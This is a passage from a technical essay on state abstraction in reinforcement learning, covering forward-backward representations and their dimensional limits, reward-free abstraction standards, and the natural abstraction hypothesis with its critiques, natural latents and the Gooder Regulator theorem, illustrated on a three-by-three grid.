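If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r(s)=f(s)^\top w$, then the action value is $\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$. The weights $w$ describe the task, and the agent fits them by least squares to a sample of states and their rewards. A later version trains one network, $\psi(s,a,w)$, to cover the optimal policy for each $w$, so the agent no longer has to compare stored policies.

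Someone still has to choose the features. Forward-backward representations, from Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier in 2021, learn them together with the policies. They write the successor measure as a product of two learned functions,

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+)\approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+)\,\rho(s^+),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data. The forward function $F$ summarises where the agent will go, and the backward function $B$ summarises the places where it may arrive. Both return lists of $d$ numbers. The task vector $z$, also a list of $d$ numbers, selects one of a family of policies:

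$$\pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

When a reward arrives, the agent averages $B$ over a sample of states, weighting each by its reward:

$$z_r=\mathbb E_{s\sim\rho}[B(s)\,r(s)].$$

It then follows $\pi_{z_r}$. To see why this works, put the product into the formula for action values. The sum over future states turns into the average that defines $z_r$, which leaves

$$Q_r^{\pi_z}(s,a)=F(s,a,z)^\top z_r.$$

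With $z=z_r$, the policy always takes the action with the highest value under that same policy. Its values therefore satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, so the policy is optimal.

If the product is exact for every $z$, this holds for any reward. On the grid, an exact version could give each cell its own coordinate in $B$, so that $z_r$ is a scaled list of the nine rewards. This version needs nine dimensions and merges no cells.

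### Which rewards a small representation can express

Suppose instead that the agent has three features, each of which is 1 in one column and 0 elsewhere, and now receives the row reward. One of the three cells in each column is rewarding. If all cells count equally, the best weight for every column is one third, so the fitted reward is one third everywhere. Every policy then has the same estimated value, 3.33, and the agent has no reason to prefer any action. A forward-backward representation fails in the same way if $B$ depends only on the column, because the row reward then produces the same task vector as a constant reward of one third.

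The agent does a little better with the corner reward. The fitted version of this reward is one third in the right column and zero elsewhere, so the agent goes right. There it has no preference between moving up, moving down and pushing against the wall. If it chooses among these three at random, it ends up spending a third of its time in the corner.

Adding three row features makes the fit exact for both the column reward and the row reward. The fit to the corner reward is still inexact, but it is highest in the corner, and the resulting policy happens to be optimal. The features still can't capture some rewards at all. If two opposite corners have a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of −1, the rewards cancel in every row and column, so the fit is zero everywhere.

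| Reward | With column features | With column and row features |
|---|---|---|
| Column | Optimal policy | Optimal policy |
| Row | No preference | Optimal policy |
| Corner | Goes right, then no preference among staying, up and down | Optimal policy |
| Opposite corners, 1 and −1 | No preference | No preference |

The last row shows that features can distinguish every state without being able to express every reward. The six features together identify every cell, so the agent could learn a good policy for the opposite-corner reward by training on that reward. It can't derive the policy from the features without that training, because no weighted sum of them gives the reward. Only five of the six features are linearly independent, since the column features add up to 1 and so do the row features. The rewards on nine cells form a nine-dimensional space, and weighted sums of the features cover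 only five of those dimensions.

A representation with fewer dimensions than the space of rewards can serve only some tasks, and its features determine which ones. The designer or the training procedure sets those features before any task is given, so the abstraction still depends on a choice of rewards.

Di Ventura and colleagues show that, if everything else is exact, the loss from a poor fit is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest gap between the reward and its fitted version. For the row reward with column features, the gap is 2/3 and the bound is 13.3. The bound is uninformative here because no policy on the grid can earn more than 10.

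They also measured the errors in a Four Rooms maze with 104 cells, small enough to compute every quantity exactly. The features marked blocks of cells. As the number of blocks grew, the fitted rewards became exact, but generalised policy improvement with a fixed set of stored policies got worse at finding the right policy, because those policies had to cover a larger space of tasks. The forward-backward method had no separate error from fitting rewards. As it gained dimensions, its product came closer to the true successor measure, but its approximation error grew because it had to generalise over more tasks. The total error was similar for all the methods, so none avoided the trade-off.

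### Can one representation optimise all rewards?

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove a general form of this limit in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*. An exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state–action pairs, which is 36 on the grid if rewards may depend on the action as well as the cell. With fewer dimensions, one can always choose a reward that makes the error in the optimal values as large as one likes. For example, multiplying the opposite-corner reward by a thousand makes the agent's loss a thousand times larger but leaves the reward's fitted version at zero. Continuous environments have infinitely many states, so no finite-dimensional representation can be exact there, however large the network that computes it.

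Zheng and colleagues also found that the targets shift during training, because the policies depend on $F$ and $F$ has to describe where those same policies lead. The usual proof that repeated Bellman updates converge therefore fails for this procedure, although the procedure may still converge in practice. They tested it in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could compute the right answers. After 100,000 training steps, the error in the successor measure was still about 0.04, and the policies still differed slightly from the optimal ones.

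Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of only the policy that collected the data. Once the reward is known, the agent takes the action with the highest value under that policy. In the same three-state environment, the errors fell below $10^{-7}$ within 40,000 steps. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since one-step FB learns an easier target, without the promise of optimal behaviour.

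How much it loses depends on the data. If the data on the grid come from random moves, one step of improvement is enough to find the best policy for the column reward. If they come from an agent that always went left, every action from the left column has a value of zero, so the improvement step has no basis for choosing right. Castro's distance merged the left and middle columns under the same policy for the same reason. An agent that learns without any reward can therefore still miss differences that matter, because its data reflect someone's earlier goals.

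The simpler method, one-step FB, did well in practice. Zheng and colleagues compared it with six others on ten sets of simulated robot tasks, and on average it scored 1.4 times as high as the original forward-backward method. It scored 645 against the original's 246 on a four-legged robot, and 378 against 271 on a running cheetah. On a two-legged walker it scored 379 against the original's 400, while the best method reached 619. On a task with a single cube, one-step FB scored 3 and the original method 2, but HILP, which learns how long it takes to get from one state to another, scored 30. The tasks in that group reward only reaching a goal, so a representation built around distances to goals suits them better, as one would expect if every limited representation favours some tasks.

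### Choosing the tasks to practise on

The forward-backward method also depends on rewards during training. It learns policies for many task vectors by sampling the vectors at random, and each vector stands for a reward. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore call such training "pseudo reward-free". Most methods draw the vectors uniformly from all directions, on the assumption that this covers the tasks fairly.

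Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, show why this works badly. Most random combinations of features describe tasks on which all achievable behaviours do about equally well. A body with a few joints can produce only certain patterns of features, and a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost at right angles to all of them. Bendib and colleagues prove that for task vectors of length 1, the average variance in return between policies is

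$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ measure how much the policies differ along each independent direction of the feature space. The features are bounded, so the sum can't keep growing, and the average falls towards zero as $d$ increases. The agent then has almost nothing to learn from.

They instead took the training tasks from recorded behaviour. They cut the recordings into pieces, summed the discounted features along each piece, and used the direction of the sum as a task vector. They then fitted a distribution to these vectors and sampled training tasks from it, leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Scores rose by 20% on average across several ways of learning the features, with improvements in 13 of 15 tests on a simulated cheetah, walker and four-legged robot. With 750 or 1,000 dimensions, the standard methods almost completely failed on the cheetah and the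 walker, while the new sampling kept most of its performance. Mixing in some uniformly drawn tasks generally reduced performance.

This is a problem for the advice to prepare for everything, because the agents improved when they practised on a narrower range of tasks. The test tasks, such as walking, running and jumping, were the kind that the recordings suggested. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that the training tasks may omit behaviour that is possible but rare in the data. Better sampling also can't recover a reward that the features don't express.

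Data limit the range of tasks in another way. In an experiment in Jeen's *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent had to learn to reach two different goals in a maze from recordings with every leftward action removed. The forward-backward method overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither goal. A version that lowered its value estimates for actions missing from the recordings reached both, so the recordings contained enough information.

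*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) examined the successor measures learned for the walker. Many values were negative, which is impossible for an amount of time, and others were far too large. Enlarging the original networks didn't raise their scores, but changing the architecture did. The shortage of dimensions behind the theorem therefore explains only some of the methods' failures on particular rewards.

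### Representations that need no reward

In 2021, Cameron Allen and co-workers proposed a definition of a good abstraction that does not mention rewards. In their Markov state abstraction, the next abstract state is as predictable from the current one as from the agent's whole history. They proved that two conditions are enough to guarantee this. First, the action taken between two consecutive states must be as predictable from the abstract states as from the original ones. Second, the abstract states must preserve how much more likely one state is to follow another than to occur by chance. In training, one network learns to predict the action (inverse dynamics), and another learns to distinguish real successive pairs from shuffled ones (a form of contrastive learning).

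On the grid, the first condition alone rules out every merger. If the agent kept only its column, it couldn't tell a move up from a move down. The eight outer cells all differ in which moves run into a wall, so when the agent stays put, the action or pair of actions that could explain it is different in each. Merging the centre with any of them confuses the moves between neighbouring cells. So this standard gives nine classes, the same as the common refinement of columns and rows, without referring to a task.

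A standard based on prediction alone can require an agent to keep more information than its whole range of tasks needs. If a video plays behind a robot, each frame makes certain next frames much more likely, so this standard requires the agent to keep track of the video even if none of the robot's tasks depend on it. The standard also provides no way to decide what to drop when capacity runs out.

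Vereecken and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't know its reward but does know which kinds of events could affect it. They call these events outcomes and describe each transition by a list of them, $\sigma(s,a,s')$. The reward in a particular task is a weighted sum of the outcomes, $\sigma(s,a,s')^\top w$. In one example, the outcomes are stepping on a green tile and stepping on a red tile. Green gives a reward of 10 in both of two tasks, while red gives −10 in one and −1 in the other. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of actions leads to the same expected sequence of outcomes from both. The states can belong to different tasks, so an agent can recognise a familiar situation in a new maze.

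If the only outcome on the grid in the running example is being in the right column, there are three classes. If being in the top row is also an outcome, there are nine. The designer can leave the weights open but has to decide which outcomes could ever have one.

To measure how much the method reduces the number of states, Vereecken and colleagues generated all 660 mazes of a certain kind, each with six cells, up to two obstacles, a start and a goal. Together they have 2,544 states, but only 370 remain after merging those with the same expected outcomes. Most of the reduction comes from mazes that are identical except for where the agent starts. Looking three moves ahead instead of six reduces the number to 217 but risks merging states that need different actions.

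Vereecken and colleagues prove that optimal policies carry over between equivalent states when both tasks have the same weights and are "plannable", meaning that a sequence of actions fixed in advance can do as well as any policy. Every task in a deterministic environment is plannable. In stochastic environments the guarantee can fail, as it does with the two doors into the grid. For any fixed sequence of moves, both doors lead to the same expected time in the right column and in the top row, so the method merges them. But an agent that sees where it has landed can adapt its route, which makes the second door better under the sum of the two rewards. Listing the top-right cell as a third outcome would separate the doors, but the designer would have to think of doing so before knowing the task.

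## The view that the world fixes the abstractions: natural abstractions

An agent that prepares for many tasks still depends on someone's choice of which rewards or outcomes could matter. On the third view, the structure of the world makes that choice unnecessary. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an abstraction as a summary of whatever information in a chunk of the world is relevant "far away", which can mean in space or time. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of learners converge on approximately the same ones.

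### What lasts in a box of gas

One of Wentworth's standard examples is a gas in a sealed, insulated box. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, and a full description would list the position and velocity of each. Suppose we know these very precisely, but not perfectly, and want to predict the state of the gas an hour from now. Collisions quickly magnify even tiny errors, so we can't predict where any particular molecule will be. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same. Pressure, volume and temperature determine all three, so they summarise nearly all the information in the early state that helps us predict the later one.

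Someone who wants to drive a piston with the gas and someone worried that the box will burst would both use these numbers. Someone who cared only about one molecule would want more detail, but after an hour the extra detail about the early state would be useless.

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth generalises this idea with the Telephone theorem, named after the game of whispering a message down a line. In a chain where each part of the world depends only on the one before, the information that later parts carry about the first can't increase. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off, and in the long run information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. Wentworth adds that perfect conservation requires some quantity to be exactly equal in different parts of the chain, as energy is at different times.

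On the grid, the position of an agent that moves at random soon depends very little on where it started. After 20 moves, the agent is in the left column with probability 0.335 if it started there and 0.332 if it started in the right column. Suppose there are two such grids, one with red walls and one with blue, and no way to get from one to the other. The colour never changes, so it is the only thing about the starting state that helps predict the distant future. Bisimulation under the column reward instead merges the two colours and keeps the columns distinct.

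The two standards give different results partly because they cover different periods. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards from the 20th step onwards carry only about 12% of the total weight, so the agent's return depends mostly on earlier steps, when its starting cell still matters. The agent, unlike the gas molecules, can also control where it goes.

### Separating the claims

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

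Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, point out that the hypothesis also requires natural abstractions to form a roughly discrete set. A spinning gear has a rotational speed $\omega$ and a temperature $T$. One learner might track both, but another might track only a mixture such as $\omega^\alpha T^\beta$, and varying $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives endlessly many slightly different abstractions. If two learners each kept one mixture, with different exponents, neither could compute the other's quantity from its own. Low-dimensional summaries therefore aren't enough for shared concepts, and the hypothesis must also include the claim that learners will pick out speed and temperature and ignore the mixtures.

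Chan and colleagues also distinguish between using an abstraction and being able to learn it. People who have never seen snow lack the concept, but they can learn it from very few examples. A weaker form of convergence requires only that general-purpose learners can learn all the natural abstractions when they need them.

Abstractability is a claim about physics and doesn't mention goals. The convergence claim has to account for them, because learners with different goals might keep different parts of the same low-dimensional summary. Chan and colleagues illustrate Wentworth's answer with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse doesn't need to track the movement of each of the cat's hairs, because noise washes out such small effects before they reach it in any predictable way. The cat's position and direction have more lasting effects, which would matter for many goals other than survival.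 On this argument, the usefulness of an abstraction depends on what the agent needs to predict, but most agents need to predict similar things. Even so, Chan and colleagues expect the best abstractions to vary slightly with a learner's values and environment.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a precise form. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observable parts of the world. A latent variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent for them if it satisfies two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the two parts are independent given $\Lambda$:

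$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

The second, redundancy, is that either part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0,$$

where $H(\Lambda\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains for someone who knows $X$. Mediation ensures that $\Lambda$ contains everything the two parts have in common, and redundancy ensures that it contains nothing else.

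The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container approximately satisfies both conditions for two well-separated chunks of the gas. Measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk give almost no information about the details of the other.

The main theorem is that if a latent variable $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and another, $\Lambda'$, satisfies redundancy, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. By redundancy, one can compute $\Lambda'$ from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, so the two computed values are too. But these values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so $\Lambda'$ can take only one value once $\Lambda$ is known.

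*Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier post, gives the example of two chunks of gas. Either chunk is enough to tell whether the temperature is above 50°C, and the chunks are independent given the pressure and temperature. As the theorem requires, the pressure and temperature together determine whether the gas is above 50°C.

A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so every other mediating variable determines it, and it determines every other redundant variable. It is therefore the smallest summary that explains how the two parts are related and the largest that one can work out from either part alone. Two natural latents for the same parts carry the same information.

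Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. Suppose two sensors on the grid independently report the agent's column. Each is right half the time and otherwise names one of the other columns at random. Their reports are related, but nothing about one can be inferred with certainty from the other, so no variable can satisfy both conditions exactly.

### Translating between two agents

Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to ask when one agent can express its concepts in terms of another's. Suppose Alice and Bob model the same world, each with their own latent variables. They assign the same probabilities to $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each of their latent variables satisfies mediation. Then Alice's latent variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

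The "if" part follows directly from the main theorem. For the converse, Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent variable, since once he knows $X_1$, he learns nothing more about it from $X_2$. Alice's variable must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so Alice's variable must be a function of $X_2$ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors. If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, then for two parts

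$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

In their example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before she starts, she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority result is nearly redundant because the two batches usually agree. They are likely to disagree only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. In those cases, the second batch leaves about one bit of uncertainty about the first result. Averaged over all biases, the uncertainty is 0.058 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits, and a more careful calculation halves this bound to 0.058 bits.

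The majority result is not a natural latent, because it accounts for less than one of the nearly 4 bits of information that the two batches share. They share this much because 900 heads in the first batch, for example, make about 900 likely in the second. The bias accounts for all of the shared information, but 1,000 flips reveal it only to limited precision, so the best candidate for a natural latent is a somewhat less precise version of the bias.

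Goals do not appear in either theorem, but they affect whether the assumptions hold, especially the assumption that the two agents make the same predictions. A value equivalent model for the column reward can be wrong about rows, so a column agent and a row agent with such models could disagree about where the same move leads. The theorem would then not apply to their concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive argument that learners will use natural latents at all. A natural latent is the smallest sufficient summary, which is useful to a system that has to pass predictions through a narrow channel. It is also information that many inputs reveal, which is useful to a system that can't rely on any single input.

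### Why an agent might keep what it doesn't yet need

An agent that learns its objective late might keep information that its present task doesn't require. For example, a household robot that looks around in the morning and gets its instructions in the afternoon has to remember whatever those instructions might concern. Wentworth turned this idea into a theorem by fixing an older one.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator Of A System Must Be A Model Of That System*, stated that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the proof shows only that the regulator's output depends only on the system's state, so a device that copied the state to its output would count as a model. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*,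 similarly objects that the definition covers systems that use no internal model.

Wentworth's replacement is known as the Gooder Regulator theorem. The regulator first receives data $X$ about the system's state $S$ and stores a summary, $M$. Later it receives further data, $Y$, which tells it what game it is playing. It then chooses an output using only $M$ and $Y$. The theorem says that $M$ must be equivalent to the Bayesian posterior $P(S\mid X)$, the probabilities that the regulator should assign to each state after seeing $X$, if four conditions hold:

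- The regulator maximises expected utility.
- The data arrive in two rounds, so the regulator has to store something in between.
- The summary contains as little information as possible without making the decisions worse.
- The games are varied enough that for any two observations with different posteriors, there is at least one $Y$ for which the best decisions differ.

The proof has two halves. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the same decisions are best in every game, so a summary $M$ that distinguished them would waste memory. If they lead to different posteriors, the best decisions differ in some game. The regulator sees only $M$ and $Y$, so it can decide differently in that game only if $M$ differs.

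The result depends mostly on the fourth condition. Suppose an agent on the grid sees its cell only once, before it learns its reward. If the only possibilities are the column and row rewards, it doesn't need to remember anything, because "always right" and "always up" are the respective optimal plans from every cell. Now suppose the reward may instead be for being in the middle cell of any one of the four sides. For any two starting cells, at least one of these rewards requires different plans, so the agent must remember exactly which cell it saw. For example, to reach the top middle cell, it has to set off in opposite directions from the top-left and top-right corners.

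So this theorem's result depends more on the range of tasks than on the world. If the range is wide enough, the agent has to keep all the information in the data about the state, whatever the individual goals are. But a complete posterior isn't yet a natural abstraction, which is supposed to leave out most details.

The two connect if the later games all concern a distant part of the world. Let $X_1$ be the first data and $X_2$ the state that matters for the games. The regulator then has to store $P(X_2\mid X_1)$. If the two parts have a natural latent $\Lambda$, this posterior depends on $X_1$ only through $\Lambda$, because $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Different values of $\Lambda$ also give different posteriors, because $X_2$ determines $\Lambda$. The smallest sufficient memory is therefore equivalent to the natural latent. In the gas example, an agent that must perform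 many different tasks with a distant chunk, and has no memory to spare, should store the temperature and discard the molecular details.

An agent with a single fixed goal may be in a similar position if it pursues the goal through many subgoals. Someone who only wants to make money may have to drive, negotiate and repair a machine, and $Y$ can then stand for the current subgoal. The proof is the same, but the subgoals may not be varied enough. The column agent's only subgoal is to get to the next column, which never depends on its row. If a locked door stood in the way and the key lay in the top row, the agent would have to keep track of rows as well.

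### What the theorems leave open

Chan and colleagues published their critique in March 2023, after discussing the programme with Wentworth. They agreed that the world has good low-dimensional summaries but thought the existing theorems provided little evidence for the main claims. No theorem implied that different learners converge. None showed that abstractions are discrete, since the mathematics defined all the redundant information together, without dividing it into separate concepts. None showed that the summaries are low-dimensional either, although Wentworth had called that claim "now basically proven". Wentworth largely agreed and admitted he had been overexcited. Conserved quantities may not be few in general, although intuitions from physics had suggested they would be.

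They also objected that information theory doesn't account for how a learner encodes what it knows. Some functions, like those used in cryptography, are easy to compute but practically impossible to invert, even when the output contains all the information in the input. Two learners might therefore have the same abstraction in the mathematical sense and still be unable to translate between their versions. Wentworth agreed too. The 2025 theorem has the same gap, because it guarantees that a translation exists but not that anyone can compute it.

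Wentworth disagreed more with Chan and colleagues about how to divide the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If we describe them by their two positions, we can tell the side from either position, so this information is redundant. If we describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, we can tell the side only from the centre of mass. Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which strongly favours one way of dividing up the world, and that redescribing each local patch separately doesn't affect the result. Chan and colleagues weren't convinced, since physicists often describe large numbers of particles by their centre of mass and their positions relative to it.

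In the grid, the natural latent depends heavily on this choice. Suppose all nine cells are equally likely and the agent has two perfect sensors. If both sensors report the cell, the natural latent is the cell, which gives nine classes. If one reports the cell and the other only the column, the natural latent is the column, which gives three classes. If one reports the column and the other the row, the reports are independent, so the natural latent is trivial and there is only one class. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the two agents already agree on the division.

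Whether an abstraction is redundant also depends on the size of the pieces. It is impossible to tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, so "dog" isn't redundant across atoms, although it may be across larger pieces. Wentworth regards the right condition for such cases as an open problem.

Another criticism was that the Telephone theorem describes only the limit of infinite distance. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy, so most useful concepts apply at some intermediate distance. Wentworth accepted the criticism and later found the finite case harder than expected. The 2025 paper is a clear advance here because its theorems apply to finite systems and bound the error.

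Wentworth has always described the hypothesis as an empirical claim. The 2021 plan was to simulate physical systems in detail, check whether the information relevant far away is low-dimensional and matches human concepts, and train agents in simulated environments with known abstractions to see whether the agents learn those abstractions. But computing the relevant information exactly takes far too long for realistic systems. Wentworth hoped to avoid this with linear approximations, but they failed because a small region of a system's possible states doesn't show which information chaos will wipe out.

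Nearly two years after Wentworth announced it, when the critique appeared, the project had produced no major experiment. Wentworth mentioned some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and said the aim was to find the right answers quickly rather than to produce defensible proof. The best evidence therefore came from elsewhere. People can learn what a new word refers to from a few examples, which suggests that they already divide the world in similar ways, and different neural networks often, though not always, learn similar features. But people share a biology and a culture, and networks often share training data, so neither comparison involves learners that differ mainly in their goals.

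## What agents with different goals agree to keep

Suppose two learners share a world, sensors and a memory limit, and differ only in their goals. They may have no concepts in common if rewards determine their abstractions, but they should largely agree if the structure of the world does.

### One particle in a box of gas

In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), Martín Soto argued to Wentworth that people find pressure a useful concept because they care about the large-scale behaviour of gases, and that an agent concerned only with the exact position of one particle would have no use for it.

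Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature are still the right summary for this agent. The particle's later position is part of the gas's later state, so a summary of all the information the early state contains about the later one also covers the particle. If the agent cared about a finer detail, such as the tenth most significant bit of the position, nothing it could observe beforehand would help predict it, so the agent would need no abstraction.

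Soto objected that knowing the pressure doesn't help locate the particle. Grouping the gas's states by pressure cuts across grouping them by the particle's position, as rows cut across columns. Wentworth answered that agents can't freely choose which grouping to track, because they can only discard information from what their observations let them distinguish. The gas is chaotic, so no realistic observation made now would show where the particle will be much later. In *The Plan* (2025), an annual update on this research, Wentworth says the same holds for an alien or a superintelligence.

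This is convincing about the gas, but it doesn't establish that the two agents will keep the same things. Physics limits what is worth keeping, but within that limit, what an agent should keep still depends on its goal. An agent that wants to know where the particle might be needs the shape of the box and can ignore the temperature, while an agent worried about the box bursting needs the temperature.

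Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer's sensors, and Wentworth agreed. Nixon (2026) makes this dependence precise in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*. The paper considers all controllers with a given amount of memory, where a controller is a simple program that chooses actions and updates its memory after each observation. Two histories belong to the same group if each controller in this set would face the same probabilities of future observations after either history. Nixon proves that this grouping is the only minimal one that preserves every prediction the controllers could test. If the controllers may change their rules between time steps, the grouping is sufficient for any objective that depends only on what the agent sees and does.

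The guarantee doesn't extend to rewards that depend on hidden states. In a standard test problem, an agent has to open one of two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. The payoff depends on where the tiger is, which the agent never observes directly. The grouping can also be finer than a particular goal requires. On the grid, an agent that sees its cell gets nine classes under any reward, although the column agent needs only three.

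### A game with thirty-six pixels

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood (2024) removes the physics and varies only the goal. An agent sees a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white, and moves a cursor one square at a time. It can flip the pixel under the cursor. After a million steps, it scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A long program could list the right colour for each of the 36 pixels, while a short one would define "top half" and "bottom half" and apply one rule to each.

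A second agent has the same view of the board and the same limit on the length of its program. It scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. Harwood expects this agent to form concepts of rim and centre, but not of top and bottom.

In this thought experiment, the top half contains 10 of the 20 rim pixels and 8 of the 16 inner ones, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim. The agents want the same colour for 18 pixels and opposite colours for the other 18.

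Harwood argues that differences in sensors, surroundings and constraints can also lead learners to form different concepts. An agent with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, and one with unlimited memory may not need abstractions. If learners converge only when they are alike in all these ways and in their goals, the claim that a "wide variety" of them converge has little content.

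Wentworth agreed that the learners must share most of their environment, but he did not agree that they need similar goals. If agents with different goals failed to converge, that would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis. The learners also don't need similar sensors if they are capable enough. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew.

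However, Wentworth expects full convergence only among agents that achieve general-purpose capability and whose goals and environment reward it. Narrower agents will use some of the natural abstractions, and those with similar goals will choose more similar ones. Under the hypothesis, they still choose from a discrete set instead of a continuum. Wentworth had given Soto a similar answer, drawing on the Gooder Regulator theorem and adding that agents that learn their immediate goals late also need to pick up new concepts quickly. Soto found it plausible that such agents would track similar things but wanted quantitative arguments.

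By this standard, the pixel agents are narrow, so they don't refute the hypothesis. Their world also has little structure for them to converge on. No pixel affects any other, so the board's behaviour gives no reason to divide it into halves rather than into rim and centre.

One reader suggested putting both agents on the same board. They would then keep flipping the 18 disputed pixels back and forth, and each would need the other's concepts to predict which pixels were about to change. This gives them a reason to converge, but only because each agent's goal has become part of the other's environment.

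Harwood also asked whether unnatural abstractions make it impossible to model the world. Wentworth replied that an agent can always reason in full detail, though this may take exponentially more computation or data, or it can use an abstraction that doesn't fit the world and make mistakes. On this view, reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use natural abstractions. That may well be true of gases, where the alternative is to follow every molecule. But it doesn't help to choose between the pixel agents' concepts, since each agent's short program is efficient and correct for its own score.

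### Concepts that only one goal needs

General-purpose capability explains why agents might share concepts for pursuing their goals, such as energy, tools and obstacles, but not why they would share the concepts that define those goals. An agent has to recognise when it has what it wants. If it wants something that hardly affects the rest of the world, it needs an extra concept that others have no reason to form. "Kosher" may be a human example, since someone who neither keeps the dietary rules nor deals with people who do would be unlikely to form that concept. A reader of *The Plan* raises a similar worry about love and humour, which may depend on how human minds are built.

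Wentworth replied to Soto that people could probably understand even a goal about patterns of molecules once they paid attention to it. But working out which concept another agent is using can be much harder than discovering a regularity in the world, because the agent's goal is unknown and its concept may build on many others. As Harwood notes, people studied honeybees' dances for years before they understood how the dances indicate where food is.

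*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) takes a position between the two sides by comparing concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins. These animals have very different ancestors, but both needed to swim fast, and they evolved similar shapes. Squid hunt in the same water without a backbone and look nothing like them. Similarly, learners may converge because they share data, architecture and a need to save memory, and diverge when one of these changes. Image classifiers, for example, usually agree with people about ordinary photographs, but changes that people barely notice can make a classifier mistake an apple for a toaster, so agreement on familiar cases is weak evidence that two learners have the same concept. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions, fooling them required changes that also made sense to people, such as adding spikes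 to an elephant to make it a dinosaur.

### What one goal prefers

*Natural Abstraction: Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures* (2023), by a writer who uses the name paulom, turns the dispute into a mathematical question. An agent finds itself in a situation $x$, and each situation is equally likely. An encoder $\phi$ reduces the situation to one of a limited number of signals, and the agent chooses its action from the signal alone, using a policy $\pi$. Its goal is a utility function $U(x,a)$, which gives the payoff for each action in each situation. The value of an encoder for this goal is the expected payoff under the best policy:

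$$U(\phi)=\max_\pi \mathbb E\big[U(x,\pi(\phi(x)))\big].$$

A deterministic encoder is a partition of the situations. For any single goal, some partition does at least as well as any randomized encoder with the same number of signals.

Every partition of the states is the best of its size for some goal. Such a goal has one action for each class, with reward 1 for taking it in that class and 0 for taking it elsewhere. This works for the columns of the grid, for the rows, and for three classes of cells scattered at random. No abstraction can therefore be ruled out without further assumptions about goals or the world.

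Even a single goal can favour unrelated abstractions at different memory sizes. Suppose there are twelve equally likely situations, arranged in three rows of four. The agent can name its row for a reward of 4 or its column for a reward of 5, and gets nothing if it is wrong. With three signals, it should track the row and earn 4 every time, because tracking three of the four columns would earn only 3.75 on average. With four signals, it should track the column and earn 5. Since the row and the column carry no information about each other, the agent with four signals should keep none of the information it kept with three.

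### What every goal agrees on

In the 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that an encoder $\phi$ is at least as good as another encoder $\phi'$ for every possible goal exactly when an agent can compute the signal of $\phi'$ from that of $\phi$, possibly with some added randomness.

One direction is easy because an agent with $\phi$ can compute $\phi'$ and then act as an agent with $\phi'$ would, so it never does worse.

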